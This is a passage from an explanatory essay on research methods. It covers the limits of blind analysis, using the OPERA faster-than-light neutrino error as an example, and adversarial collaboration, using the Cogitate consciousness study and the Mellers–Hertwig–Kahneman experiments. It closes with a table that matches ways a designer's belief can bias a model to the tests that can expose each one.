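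Blinding requires someone to keep the secret, and it can hide useful warnings as well as information that might bias the analysis. It also can't correct faulty measurements. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled from Geneva to central Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The physicists had used outdated timing corrections during the analysis so that they couldn't see how the result compared with the speed of light. But a loose fibre-optic cable had distorted the timing. Almost no physicist believed the result, so the team kept looking for an error and found the cable. The prior belief was right, and a rule against acting on it after the result was known would have done harm.

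### Agreeing on a test with rivals

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together. Each side says in advance which results its theory predicts and which would count against it. They look for a result that would be much more likely under one theory than the other. This can expose a test that favours one side, because the other side has a reason to object before anyone collects the data.

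*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) tested two theories in this way. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and laboratories that backed neither recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation, and the burst was mostly missing. Some of each theory's other predictions succeeded, but a supporter testing only one theory might never have chosen the prediction that failed.

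The main drawback is time, as this project took more than five years from the first plans to publication. Agreeing on the method also doesn't guarantee agreement on the result. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman (2001) give an example in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether people make fewer errors in judging probabilities when a question asks about numbers of people instead of chances. With Mellers as arbiter, they agreed on a series of experiments but still interpreted the findings differently.

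This approach could help with the dispute over immigration researchers' views. The two sides already share the data, and much of their disagreement is about how to code disciplines and weight the estimates. Since both now know how each choice affects the result, they would need to agree on the coding and then apply it to a new group of teams.

### Matching the test to the belief

The closed dropout model could pass several of these tests and still attribute a dropout to poverty when the real cause was illness, so the right test depends on how the designers' belief could have entered the model.

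| How the belief could enter | Test that can expose it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The team tries analyses until one agrees | Preregistration, or the whole procedure run on shuffled data | A plan that could only agree |
| The team checks unwelcome results harder | Blind analysis | Faulty measurements |
| The features omit a rival cause | Simulated data in which the rival is the cause, or a model that includes it | Causes nobody has thought of |
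| The result depends on one choice of measure or method | Many specifications or many analysts | Mistakes that all the analyses share |
| The method credits a network with patterns already in its input | Random-network controls | Features that a network learned but doesn't use |
| The inputs define the label or record experts' suspicions | The circularity test for definitions and the timing cut for suspicions | Suspicions that also shaped the labels |
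| A rubric leaves out part of quality | Held-out criteria | Qualities missing from both lists |
| The test favours one theory | Adversarial collaboration | Assumptions that the rivals share |
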